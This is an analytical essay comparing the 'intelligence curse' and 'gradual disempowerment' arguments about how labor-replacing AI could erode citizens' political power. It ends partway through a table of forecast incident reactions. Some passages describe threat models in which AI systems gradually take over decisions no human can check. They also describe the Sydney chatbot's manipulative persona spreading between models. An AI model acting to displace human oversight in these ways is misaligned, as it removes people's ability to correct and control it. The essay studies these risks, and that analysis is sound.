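Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its institutions. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and working courts, when it found its large oil fields at the end of the 1960s. They conclude that few countries could copy it. Wiens (2013) presents a formal model in which resource wealth itself can keep bad institutions in place, so a country that becomes rich before it reforms may find reform harder. If the same holds for AI, democracies would have to be strong before the new income arrived.

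Karl's example of Venezuela is less comforting for established democracies. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and it has since become an autocracy. Low oil prices had impoverished many Venezuelans by then, so abundant oil money was not the only cause. But the democracy had used oil money to buy support, and it was in trouble when that money ran short.

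Drago and Laine use Saudi Arabia as their example of a state escaping the curse, since it is trying to build other industries before demand for oil declines. They find it unsurprising that the government has also reformed its treatment of women. The timing fits their theory, because an economy that needs more workers gains from letting women work and drive to their jobs. But in May 2018, a few weeks before women could legally drive, the authorities arrested several activists who had campaigned for that right. The government wanted women's work without giving them political influence, so their economic usefulness improved their lives but did not make the rulers answerable to them.

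### What carries over to AI?

Oil can make a government rich without making people's skills worthless. A Norwegian engineer still earns a salary and pays tax on it, so Norway has an economic reason to train engineers as well as a democratic one. No rich democracy has yet had to rely on the democratic reason alone. Evidence from such countries supports only the claim that a large new source of income need not destroy good institutions. It gives Drago and Laine little reason to expect neglect, but their critics can't use it to show what voters would achieve if hardly anyone had a job.

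The Gulf monarchies come closer to this situation, because their economies depend less on citizens' work. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than 90% of the workforce and have few rights. The economy could do without citizens more easily, yet they receive free education and health care and often well-paid government jobs. Employers can replace a foreign worker with another from abroad, so foreign workers have little leverage even though the economy depends on them. Citizens have leverage even when their work is not essential, because the rulers need their acceptance.

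For autocracies, then, the evidence supports a version of the analogy in which whether a ruler neglects his people depends on how much he fears them. Income that doesn't come from the population probably helps a ruler stay in power, but he may spend a lot of it on people who could overthrow him. An autocrat with AI income would have the same reason to be generous as Qaboos did, unless surveillance and automated weapons made revolt hopeless. He would then have as little reason to build schools as Said did before the rebellion, and he would not need to train people to run the oil industry or the army either.

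## Could citizens still hold governments to account?

The strongest objection to the intelligence curse is that voters can remove an elected government without a revolt. An autocrat who no longer fears revolt has little reason to spend money on his people, but if AI put most workers in a democracy out of a job, they could still vote and would form a majority of the electorate. A party that proposed to let the owners of data centers keep everything would therefore struggle to win. Drago and Laine partly accept this objection for stable democracies.

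Proponents of the argument usually reply that elections constrain governments only because governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If so, voters could keep the right to vote and still lose their power over the government.

### Why does a defeated government leave?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine trace citizens' bargaining power to the government's need for their labor. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave office, for example, still needs soldiers to protect him, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce something he can tax. If enough of them refuse to cooperate, he loses power.

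People have stopped seizures of power by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of mutinous troops took control of Berlin. Senior civil servants would not work for him, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them avoided using force, and legislators got inside and voted against martial law, which ended after about six hours.

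Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this everyday dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite research by van Noort on one way this happened. When more people work in manufacturing, mass protest becomes more likely and harder to suppress, which makes democracy more likely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly argues that governments built the welfare state to head off socialist revolution. If AI and robots ended the elite's dependence on everyone else, he says, the elite would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an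 unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

Some democracies have already stopped needing mass armies, which provides a partial test. Britain's last conscripts left the forces in 1963, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took votes away afterward, and both now spend a larger share of national income on pensions and health care than they did then. Ordinary people kept their political influence after losing their military importance, but they were still indispensable to the economy.

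Rich democracies have been very durable. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed with an average income above Argentina's 1975 level. If wealth protects democracy, AI should make it safer by making countries richer. But most rich democracies became rich through the work of educated people whose cooperation their governments needed. If that need protected democracy, AI would remove the protection by doing those people's work. Researchers can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because wealth and the need for educated workers nearly always came together.

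### The case from history

Drago and Laine argue more broadly that economic and military incentives shape institutions in the long run, even if habit and culture delay the effect. They rely first on the historian Ian Morris, who argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that a society's values follow from how it gets energy. Hunter-gatherers mostly tolerated little hierarchy. Almost all farming societies developed strict ranks and put men in charge of women. Industrial states benefited from efficient markets, educated workers, customers with money to spend, and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs to do their jobs.

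According to a footnote in the series, the farming societies that were much less patriarchal mostly used hoes, while plows rewarded male upper-body strength. This comparison is better evidence than the contrast between farming and industrial societies, because two kinds of farming society differ in fewer other ways.

Morris's theory needs a mechanism that makes societies adopt institutions suited to their technology, and Drago and Laine find one in competition between states. *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), models this mechanism. "Anarchy" here means that no world government exists to protect one state from another. New technology makes new kinds of society possible, but a state can keep a given kind only if it remains strong enough to survive against its rivals.

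Drago and Laine adapt two diagrams from the paper, which rank possible societies by how well people live in them and how well the societies compete. In the first, a technology makes possible a society that is both more competitive and better to live in. Competition pushes states toward it, and welfare rises. In the second, some of the societies the technology makes possible are better to live in, but the most competitive ones are worse. States have to match them or lose, so welfare falls even if every government chooses the best society that can survive.

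The following numbers are invented. Suppose a society survives if its strength is within 10 points of the strongest society anyone could build.

| Situation | Possible societies | Strength needed | Welfare in the best survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | Strength 50, welfare 40; strength 30, welfare 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Helpful technology | The same two, plus strength 80, welfare 70 | 70 | 70 |
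| Harmful technology | The first two, plus strength 80, welfare 20; strength 60, welfare 90 | 70 | 20 |

In the last row, people know how to build a society with a welfare of 90 but have to live in one with a welfare of 20. Drago and Laine think most technologies have been helpful in this sense. Iron weapons were helpful because a state that armed much of its population could beat one that relied on a few charioteers with bronze weapons. Labor-replacing AI might be harmful because a state that spent its AI income on more data centers and weapons could overtake one that spent it on people.

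Other research supports parts of this mechanism. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign states gained an advantage over rival forms of organization partly by standardizing things like weights and measures, which strengthened their economies and their capacity for war. *Technological Change and the International System* studies two centuries of data and finds that countries adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated among states, because leaders fear attack or coercion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI and expects that automated labor could become the source of economic competitiveness. A government that protected human jobs for their own sake might then lose military power.

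### How much does the history prove?

The examples are selective. Assyrian infantry also carried iron weapons, yet Assyria's kings shared very little power, and Roman soldiers carried them under both the Republic and the emperors. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a model similar to the bronze and iron story, in which military technology that favors looters, such as horsemen, tends to produce monarchies. But it also notes that some early states were republican or mixed, so weapons probably make some kinds of government more likely without determining which one a country gets.

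The industrial examples have the same weakness. Stalin needed millions of workers and soldiers and built schools and clinics for them, but he did not let them choose their government. China has become an industrial power without becoming a democracy. A state that needs its people therefore has a reason to invest in them, as the intelligence curse argument assumes, but it need not give them a vote. Drago and Laine could reply that democracy requires the mass of people to be economically important, even if that isn't enough to produce it. That is possible, but these cases can't show it.

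Ideas have sometimes moved governments to act against their financial interests. Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833 after decades of religious and popular campaigning, even though the enslaved people had almost no leverage over Parliament. But the slave owners had a lot of influence, and it shaped the terms. The government borrowed £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, to compensate them, while the people they had enslaved received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners for several more years.

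Institutions can also outlast the conditions that favored them. The Republic of Venice survived until 1797, long after larger territorial states had become stronger. A formal model that Acemoglu helped develop offers one explanation. In the model, an inclusive state returns to its previous condition after a small disturbance, so a modest change in incentives may have no visible effect. A large enough change can move the society toward a different kind of state, and it does not return by itself.

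The historical comparison is harder to use if AI replaces labor quickly. Iron spread over centuries, and Britain's first major electoral reform, in 1832, came almost a hundred years before women won equal voting rights with men in 1928. If labor-replacing AI arrived over a decade or two, rivals would have little time to conquer generous states, whose institutions might survive for a generation out of habit. The history that Drago and Laine cite is therefore better evidence about what could last in the long run than about what would happen first.

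Some transitions have been fast, though. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. The parallel with the intelligence curse goes further than he notes, because the samurai also lived on payments from the state. Japan's new government introduced conscription in 1873, replaced the samurai's stipends with bonds in 1876, and used its conscript army to crush their largest rebellion the following year. Many of the officials who made these decisions were samurai themselves, so sympathy for their own class did not protect its income. The samurai were only about 5% of the population and could not vote, whereas people without jobs in a modern democracy would be a majority with the right to vote. Still, it took a government facing foreign rivals less than ten years to end the privileges of a group it no longer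 needed.

### How could AI weaken refusal?

Strikes would lose their force gradually, because some workers would keep their jobs longer than others. If AI replaced office workers first, electricians and nurses could still shut down a city after accountants no longer could. But they probably would not strike on the accountants' behalf.

Bullock and colleagues analyze the state's side of the change using the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to provide order and services, and society is strong enough to restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson call the state a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as examples of a Despotic Leviathan, which dominates society, and the Democratic Republic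 of Congo as an example of an Absent Leviathan, which is too weak to govern. In Britain and the United States, state and society grew strong together.

AI could push a country toward despotism by making surveillance cheap. Police usually look through camera footage only after someone reports a crime, but an AI system could analyze every feed continuously. Bullock and colleagues warn that this might lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offense. They point to Tesla, which had to recall its self-driving software in 2022 because it rolled through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers often do. Perfect enforcement would also discourage political dissent. Protesters often block a street or march without a permit, and a government could identify and fine every one of them instead of using violence.

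Automation would also reduce the number of people who can refuse an order. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to speed the growth of "system-level" bureaucracies, in which software makes most decisions and few or no officials deal with the public. Unless governments deliberately spread control over these systems, very few people would have it.

Suppose a leader wants to ignore an election result and needs all 50 of the commanders involved to obey. If each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 obey is about 8%. If automated forces reduce the number of commanders he needs to three, the chance rises to about 86%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so refusals tend to cluster, and a coup can survive a few of them. But a leader who needs only three people can choose his closest friends.

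An AI system could in principle refuse an illegal order too. Bullock and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI agents would reliably share the loyalties officials bring to their jobs, and they note that people cannot punish an AI as they would a person. A soldier may refuse to shoot at a crowd because he fears prison or because his sister is in the crowd. An AI would refuse only if its developers had made it do so, and a government that controlled it might be able to retrain it to obey.

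Citizens would have AI as well. Bullock and colleagues describe how people could use it to hide their communications and finances, and how billions of AI agents acting for their users could create more activity than a state could monitor. They also think AI could help millions of people take part in policymaking, or represent the views of those who lack the time. These tools would help citizens say what they want and coordinate with one another, but would not by themselves make the government comply. AI would probably help citizens protect their privacy more than it would help them revolt, because hiding from a tax office is easier than resisting armed drones.

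If private groups adopted AI much faster than the government did, the country might move toward an Absent Leviathan instead. That would not help people without jobs either, because even if they won every election, the government might still be too weak to collect taxes from AI companies.

States may also be slow to use the power that AI offers. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which a model correctly identified fraudulent companies, and inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist. The tax department's response was still slow and inconsistent because it had no procedure for acting on the results. Such slowness might give democracies some years to adapt, but it gives less protection against a leader who cares only about controlling the army and the police.

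### Could AI end the competition?

If rivalry between states would force governments to neglect their people, ending it might prevent the neglect. Drago and Laine consider three ways AI might end the rivalry.

The first is abundance, which could leave people comfortable even after they had lost power. In the invented example, if abundance added 50 points of welfare to every possible society, people under the harmful technology would have 70 points, up from the 40 they started with. But Drago and Laine observe that tensions between countries have risen sharply at a time of record wealth. They also argue that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power, however comfortable it is. The second argument is stronger, because people could be well off for decades and still have no way to object when a new ruler or technology made them worse off.

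Some people hope instead that one benevolent government or company will use AI to dominate the world. With no rivals to fear, it could choose the best society available, the one with a welfare of 90 in the example. Drago and Laine think this is unlikely, because they expect AI to improve gradually and a shortage of robots to slow its effects, which would give several competitors time to keep up. They mainly object that nobody could correct a corrupt winner, or a bad successor to a good one. They add that people who seek power for the common good have very often ended up using it for themselves.

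A model of conflict between societies gives another reason for doubt. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2011) finds that when outsiders have little influence, conflict tends to leave one dominant state. In a simple version where institutions differ in how exclusive they are, that state imposes inefficiently high taxes, overpays its officials and leaves its people badly off. States in the model win because they are powerful. This does not rule out a winner that treats its people better, but it suggests that conflict would not favor one.

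Better coordination is the most attractive of the three. Drago and Laine mention a "Choice Transition", after which people's considered preferences, rather than competitive pressure, would shape history. Bullock and colleagues describe some tools this might require. AI agents could gather information, and negotiate and enforce agreements that are now impractical to arrange. New commitment devices could make promises more credible. Two rival states might then agree to limit their military use of AI and spend the savings on their people. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles despite deep distrust, partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Satellites can also find data centers, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing.

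Drago and Laine doubt that such tools, or institutions ready to use them, will arrive before AI replaces most labor. Even if they arrived in time, easier bargaining would mainly help those who have something to offer. Rival governments have things to offer each other, so AI might well help them make peace. But if nobody needed citizens' work, taxes or obedience, citizens would have little to offer their government except their votes.

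### What would keep citizens' political weight above zero?

In the earlier model of a ruler's choice, no amount of wealth helps people whose political weight is zero. Elections can keep that weight above zero as long as the forces that carry out the government's orders would obey the winner and not the loser. Today that obedience depends mostly on human soldiers and officials. If machines replaced them, it would depend on who could command the machines. A democracy would then be much safer if no president, minister or company could use the machines without the consent of others who had reason to object.

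Divisions among the powerful would also help. British Conservatives under Benjamin Disraeli extended the vote to many urban workers in 1867, partly to outmaneuver the Liberals. Rival politicians and companies can need public support against one another even when none of them needs the public's labor. Citizens would have less of this influence if a single company or faction controlled the best AI, and little of it in a country where rivals could settle their disputes by force.

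Voters would also have to act early. A law that divides control over automated forces is easier to pass while human soldiers can still refuse orders and a general strike can still stop the economy. If citizens waited until nearly all jobs had gone, they would have little leverage to make a government limit its own power.

Citizens of autocracies can't rely on elections to hold their rulers to account, only on the rulers' fear of revolt. Automating the army and the police may therefore matter more for these citizens than automating their jobs.

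## How does the argument relate to gradual disempowerment?

Kulveit and colleagues published a second argument about AI and political power, which they call gradual disempowerment, in the same month as Drago's first post. They argue that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, people lose influence over all three, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Like Drago and Laine, they think institutions treat people well largely because they need them. But they think the owners of AI could also lose control, and the process could end in human extinction.

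The two arguments seem to have started separately. Laine's essay and Drago's January post came out a few weeks before the gradual disempowerment paper, which cites neither. In their April series, Drago and Laine link to the paper several times and thank David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, for reviewing drafts.

### Why do institutions serve people at all?

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying coffee to show that the economy serves people without anyone having designed it to. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because many farmers, shippers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and she can pay for it mainly because somebody pays for her work. They argue that governments and cultures also give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly.

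People keep these systems useful partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly just by taking part in them. A tax office, for example, depends on clerks who turn up for work and on taxpayers who mostly pay without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this everyday dependence because no society has ever been without it.

AI could weaken people's influence as both consumers and workers. A boycott has little effect if the people boycotting have little money. A company with a harmful product may struggle to recruit good staff today, but it could buy competent AI systems that wouldn't refuse to work on the product.

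Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst governments have needed people, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. But some have survived extreme failures, as North Korea's government did in the 1990s, when a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people. A government's dependence on people's work does not guarantee them much protection, so people in the most brutal states may have less to lose than the argument implies.

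"Gradual Disempowerment" differs most from the intelligence curse argument in its account of culture. It treats beliefs, customs and art as things that compete to spread. A recipe spreads because it feeds people well, while a conspiracy theory may spread because it is exciting. Until now, all of them have needed human carriers, which has limited the harm they can do, since a cult that killed all its members would die with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on ideas themselves, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

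As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. They acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The example shows that models can pick up a personality from one another's published output, but not that a culture can survive without a human audience, because Sydney spread mostly through people who found it fascinating.

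### Taxes, soldiers and laws

The two arguments are most similar in the passage on the state. Kulveit and colleagues consider what citizens contribute to a government through taxes, the security forces and the legal system, and how AI could replace each contribution.

"Gradual Disempowerment" makes nearly the same point about taxes as Drago and Laine, and also uses rentier states as its example. It emphasizes that such states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, while ordinary people, who pay little tax, take less part in politics. As with other claims about oil and democracy, the evidence for this is better in autocracies than in established democracies.

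Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders and because they have ties to the places they come from. A government that badly mistreats its soldiers' home towns risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while someone else overthrows it. Automated forces have no home towns, so a government that relied on them could mistreat any part of the country at less risk to itself.

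Drago and Laine say much less about the law than Kulveit and colleagues do. People now write the laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI took over this work, the law might become too complicated for people to use. If an AI system revised the rules on disability benefits every week, and they ran to 40,000 pages, a claimant could still appeal a refusal, but she would need another AI system to tell her what the rules were, and the judge would need one to check the answer. Many people already need an accountant to understand their taxes, so at first this would only worsen an existing problem, but it would become a new kind of problem once no accountant, lawyer or legislator could follow the rules either.

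### How would a loss in one system spread to the others?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can travel between economic and political systems in either direction, so people may not be able to count on the state to rescue them from a bad economy, or on voters to rescue them from a bad state. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its profits to advertise and to lobby for weaker rules, and the weaker rules then brought it more profit.

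Tobacco also gives some reason for optimism, because the industry eventually lost. More than 40% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and only a little over a tenth do now, after public health campaigns, lawsuits, taxes and smoking bans. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the doctors, jurors and voters who beat the industry lived in a society that still needed them. Even so, tobacco shows that one system can correct another after a long period of capture, if enough people keep some influence.

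Solving the problem in one part of society can also move it to another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone enough to live on. The government no longer depends on people's taxes, and it can threaten to cut off their payments. If people responded by giving voters more direct control over the government, policy would depend more on what voters believed, so whoever shaped the culture, including AI systems, would gain power over the state.

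This is a real cost of redistribution, but not a reason to reject it. Retired people depend on state pensions and have not become politically powerless. A payment that courts can enforce and no minister can withhold from an individual gives the government much less leverage than one that officials can grant or refuse. How far the burden shifts depends on the rules for the payment.

### One country, two predictions

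Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from three AI companies, and few of its citizens have paid work. Both arguments predict that the government will be tempted to spend less on schools, but they differ on who will make that decision.

| Question | Drago and Laine | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the money? | Ministers and company owners, at least for a while | Ministers in name, but increasingly the AI systems that advise them |
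| Why does school spending fall? | Educating people no longer brings in revenue | The same reason, and citizens can no longer follow or challenge the budget |
| Would a generous basic income solve the problem? | Only as long as voters could make the government keep paying | It would keep people fed but make them dependent on the state |
| Could a new president who cared about schools restore them? | Yes, though the country might fall behind its rivals | Perhaps not, if nobody in the government could run it without the AI systems |

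The last row shows the clearest difference. Under the intelligence curse, someone is in charge but has little reason to help citizens. Under gradual disempowerment, a president may want to help but find that every budget she can draw up depends on advice she can't check, from AI systems her officials can't replace.

Drago and Laine measure the curse by the sources of a government's revenue, and by that standard this country is already in trouble. Kulveit and colleagues would also ask how many important decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how complicated the laws have become. If officials regularly overruled their AI advisers and the state still worked, the country might have the intelligence curse but not gradual disempowerment.

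### Would the owners keep control?

Drago and Laine expect the winners to be people, writing that powerful actors will be "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)". The words in parentheses allow for gradual disempowerment. In the last stage of their forecast about companies, a board dismisses the human executives because AI runs the business better. Laine also writes in his chapter that in the very worst case humanity could die out because society slowly came to favor AI's power over human prosperity.

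Kulveit and colleagues explain how owners might lose control without anyone taking it from them. A company that has a person review each investment is slower than a competitor that lets AI decide. Both may eventually let AI make nearly all the decisions, at a speed and scale that no shareholder can follow. The shareholders would still own the companies but would know little about what they were doing.

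"Gradual Disempowerment" also cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not protect people's power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were far richer than the first factory owners, but still lost power to them during the Industrial Revolution. This challenges Laine's claim that people who own a lot of capital when labor-replacing AI arrives will have a permanent advantage. But the aristocrats declined very slowly. They dominated British cabinets for much of the nineteenth century, and the House of Lords kept its veto over most legislation until 1911. They also lost to other people, so the example is better evidence that one elite can replace another than that AI could replace all human elites.

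Neither argument depends on AI systems rebelling. Drago and Laine assume that AI obeys the people who control it, and they treat rogue AI as a separate danger. Kulveit and colleagues allow for disobedient AI, but they argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every system did the task it was given.

The two arguments may differ less in speed than the word "gradual" suggests. Kulveit and colleagues use it to distinguish their scenario from a sudden AI takeover, but the scenario could still unfold quickly by historical standards. Drago expected the outcome to be settled within one to five years of capable AI becoming widely available. In the April series, he and Laine wanted the change to take as long as possible, to give people time to organize and acquire a share of the AI economy. They mention the danger of a slow change going unnoticed, but expect AI to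 improve too fast for that. Kulveit and colleagues take the danger more seriously, because prosperity could hide the loss of influence for years.

Drago and Laine treat culture mainly as a source of delay, since customs and institutions change slowly. Laine also expects a future underclass to accept its position, as he thinks most feudal peasants did. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about culture, the intelligence curse is harder to escape than Drago and Laine believe. Their hope for democracies depends on voters overriding the new incentives, which they could do only if they still recognized their own interests.

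The remedies overlap more than the diagnoses. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, want stronger democratic processes, AI that represents individual people, and limits on AI systems owning property. Drago and Laine put more weight on keeping people economically useful and offer a detailed program for it. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. They call for research on how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

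### Earlier versions of the idea

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng made the comparison with oil before 2025, in a newsletter piece called *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. It answers an argument that the investor Marc Andreessen published in June 2023, so it probably dates from that summer. Ng describes a ruler who hires foreign contractors to pump oil and uses the proceeds to pay his security forces, and so has little reason to educate or protect the rest of the population. Ng feared that if AI did most people's work better and more cheaply, some governments, especially in less democratic countries, would decide that people no longer mattered.

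Andreessen argued that AI would not concentrate power, because companies want as many customers as possible, as Tesla does for its cars. Ng replied that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one. That is true of cars, but AI may be much cheaper, so people with very little money might still be able to use it. Using it would not give them any leverage over the company that made it.

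*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) had reached a similar conclusion without relying on an analogy to oil. Democracy was rare for most of history, and the few ancient states that came close to it tended to become less democratic as they grew or fell under larger powers. Garfinkel suggested that industrialization may have helped democracy spread, and that automation could reverse this. He thought it more likely than not that dictatorship would again become the usual form of government. When a reader doubted that companies would build very general AI, he replied that his prediction required only that human workers become unnecessary and comparatively expensive, and that a large collection of narrow systems could be enough for this.

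His argument also suggests that although voters without jobs would probably demand a larger share of AI income, this would give the owners of AI more to lose from elections. As the value of labor falls, elites have less reason to accept democracy while everyone else has more reason to demand radical redistribution, so a democracy could be in most danger when its voters are most united behind that demand.

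In a 2024 post, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described an even darker version, which he calls extinction by industrial dehumanization. In this scenario, companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can supply each other with everything they need. Such an economy could keep growing while it polluted the air or used up resources that people need to live. In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance that people will cede control after AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. These figures are his personal belief, and the passage doesn't derive them from a model. Drago and Laine link to his post in their chapter defining the curse, where they describe an economy that could run without human consumers.

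The central idea of the intelligence curse is older than the name. Drago and Laine added explanations of how the change might spread through a company, why talented people without money would lose their chance to rise, and how some resource-rich states had avoided the worst outcomes. They also expanded Ng's brief suggestion of cheaper AI tools and more training into a long list of technologies and policies. When they announced the series, they described most of its content as brand new.

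### Who has taken up the argument?

The most prominent person to adopt the premise is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its social contract may stop working if people lose this leverage. His agreement is notable because his company is trying to build the technology in question, but it adds no new evidence, and he has an interest in persuading the public that the technology is powerful.

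Economists and political scientists have studied similar risks. Carvalho's paper, dated 29 January 2025, also warns that elites could stop depending on everyone else, so the idea was already circulating that month. Boix's *AI and democracy* describes a risk that depends less on AI replacing all human work. If automation lets rich countries bring factories home, poorer countries could lose industries that would have made them richer and more equal, and wealth and equality help democracies survive. Better surveillance would make matters worse. These countries could also lose jobs to AI without having any AI companies to tax, a problem that comparisons with oil producers tend to obscure.

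The argument has also spread among people who work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on the subject, has made an audio recording of Drago and Laine's series. But the forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* criticizes writing on AI and democracy for still concentrating on deepfakes, bots and polarization. Those are ways to manipulate information that leave the balance of power between citizens and the state roughly unchanged.

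Woodhouse pushes the premise too far in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, claiming that democracy is impossible where labor is cheap and that a state that does not need people's work will respond only to oligarchs. India is a counterexample, since it has held competitive elections for most of the time since 1952 despite very low wages.

The two arguments can also fall under different doctrines about AI's future. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) group experts' views by what they expect AI to do. They place gradually handing over control to AI under the "extinction doctrine", along with sudden AI takeovers. They place extreme concentration of power under the "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect people to remain in the economy at least as owners and consumers. The intelligence curse fits the replacement doctrine better, though Amadori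 and colleagues note that the boundaries between doctrines are porous.

### Wouldn't loyal AI protect its users?

If everyone had an AI adviser that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and tell them what to do about it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a related objection in an online comment on the gradual disempowerment paper. He doubted the scenario was plausible if developers could make individual AI systems do what people intended without much extra cost. He was more worried that some people would use obedient AI to take power from others, which he saw as a different problem with different solutions.

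Kulveit and colleagues mainly reply that loyalty to individuals does not solve problems that individuals create together. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs, for example, each company gains by automating even though all of them lose customers. A perfectly loyal adviser might therefore tell a shop owner to replace her staff. Kulveit has also compared some of the more hopeful replies to a shell game, in which people who admit that the economy might fail them assume that the state will step in, and people who doubt the state trust culture instead.

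Loyal advisers could still make cooperation easier. The shop owner's adviser could negotiate with a thousand others and draft an agreement that bound them all. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since they suggest AI delegates that represent people faithfully as one remedy. The disagreement is therefore about whether such agreements would come soon enough and hold against companies or countries that refused to join.

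The objection is stronger against gradual disempowerment than against the intelligence curse. The owner of an AI company has money, property and machines, so an adviser that warned her she was losing control could help her keep it. A citizen with no job or savings might get equally good advice and still have nothing to bargain with. Drago and Laine already assume that AI is obedient, and they worry that most of it will obey someone else. A loyal adviser would be most useful to that citizen while she still had a job, a vote that counted and time to act on its advice.

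## Could technology keep people economically necessary?

Drago and Laine propose a program in three parts, which they call Avert, Diffuse and Democratize. The first two rely mainly on technology. Avert means building defenses against AI-enabled disasters, so that fear of them doesn't lead governments to concentrate control of AI. Diffuse means spreading AI that makes people more productive, so that states and companies keep gaining from investing in people.

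Both parts rest on differential technological development, an idea Drago and Laine take from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The idea is that people can choose which technologies to build, though not which ones are possible. Their example is the personal computer. They argue that if it had never taken off, computers would have gone on helping large companies and bureaucracies consolidate power.

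The account of history in "The Intelligence Curse" limits how far augmentation can go. If rivalry forces states to adopt whatever makes them strong, a country of people using AI tools will last only while it can compete with a country that automates everything. "The Intelligence Curse" more or less accepts this. It doesn't expect augmentation to work forever. The goal is for it to last long enough for people to acquire property, skills and political protection.

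### Why would preventing disasters protect people's power?

If someone used AI to start a pandemic, voters might welcome a law that let only one government agency run powerful models. Drago and Laine fear that such an agency would control technological progress and most of the economy, and would never give up that control. They cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments gain powers in a crisis and tend to keep them afterward.

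They object to several existing proposals on these grounds. One is the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a government-led AI project. Another is the campaign group PauseAI's proposal for an international body that would decide who may train large models. PauseAI concedes that this could create a single point of failure. A third is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, though Bostrom offered it more as an illustration of what prevention might require than as a policy.

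Avert is supposed to make such measures unnecessary. Companies that make DNA to order would check who their customers are and screen orders for dangerous sequences, including ones that match no known pathogen. Cities would test wastewater for any fast-spreading pathogen, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air. Programmers would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Researchers would work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers give them, and on containing those that don't. Drago and Laine want governments to fund all this through crash programs like Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States.

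No single defense has to be perfect. If four defenses each stop 80% of the attacks that reach them, only 1 in 625 attacks gets through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But this assumes the defenses fail independently. If two of them always failed together, because a new virus escaped both for the same reason, 1 in 125 attacks would succeed.

Better defenses would weaken only one of the motives for centralizing AI. A government may also want to control AI to build better weapons than its rivals, and wastewater tests would not reduce that motive.

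### How did governments react to the incidents of 2026?

In April 2025, Drago and Laine forecast how governments would react to different kinds of AI incident.

| Incident | Expected reaction |
|---|---|
| An apparent malfunction that does little harm | No change in policy |
| A person uses AI to do limited harm | Small changes, mostly to liability and criminal penalties |
| AI or a group from a rival country causes a large disaster | A push to speed up AI at home |
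| A person causes a large disaster, clearly with the help of AI | Centralization |
| An AI system causes a large disaster by itself, or tries to | Centralization |

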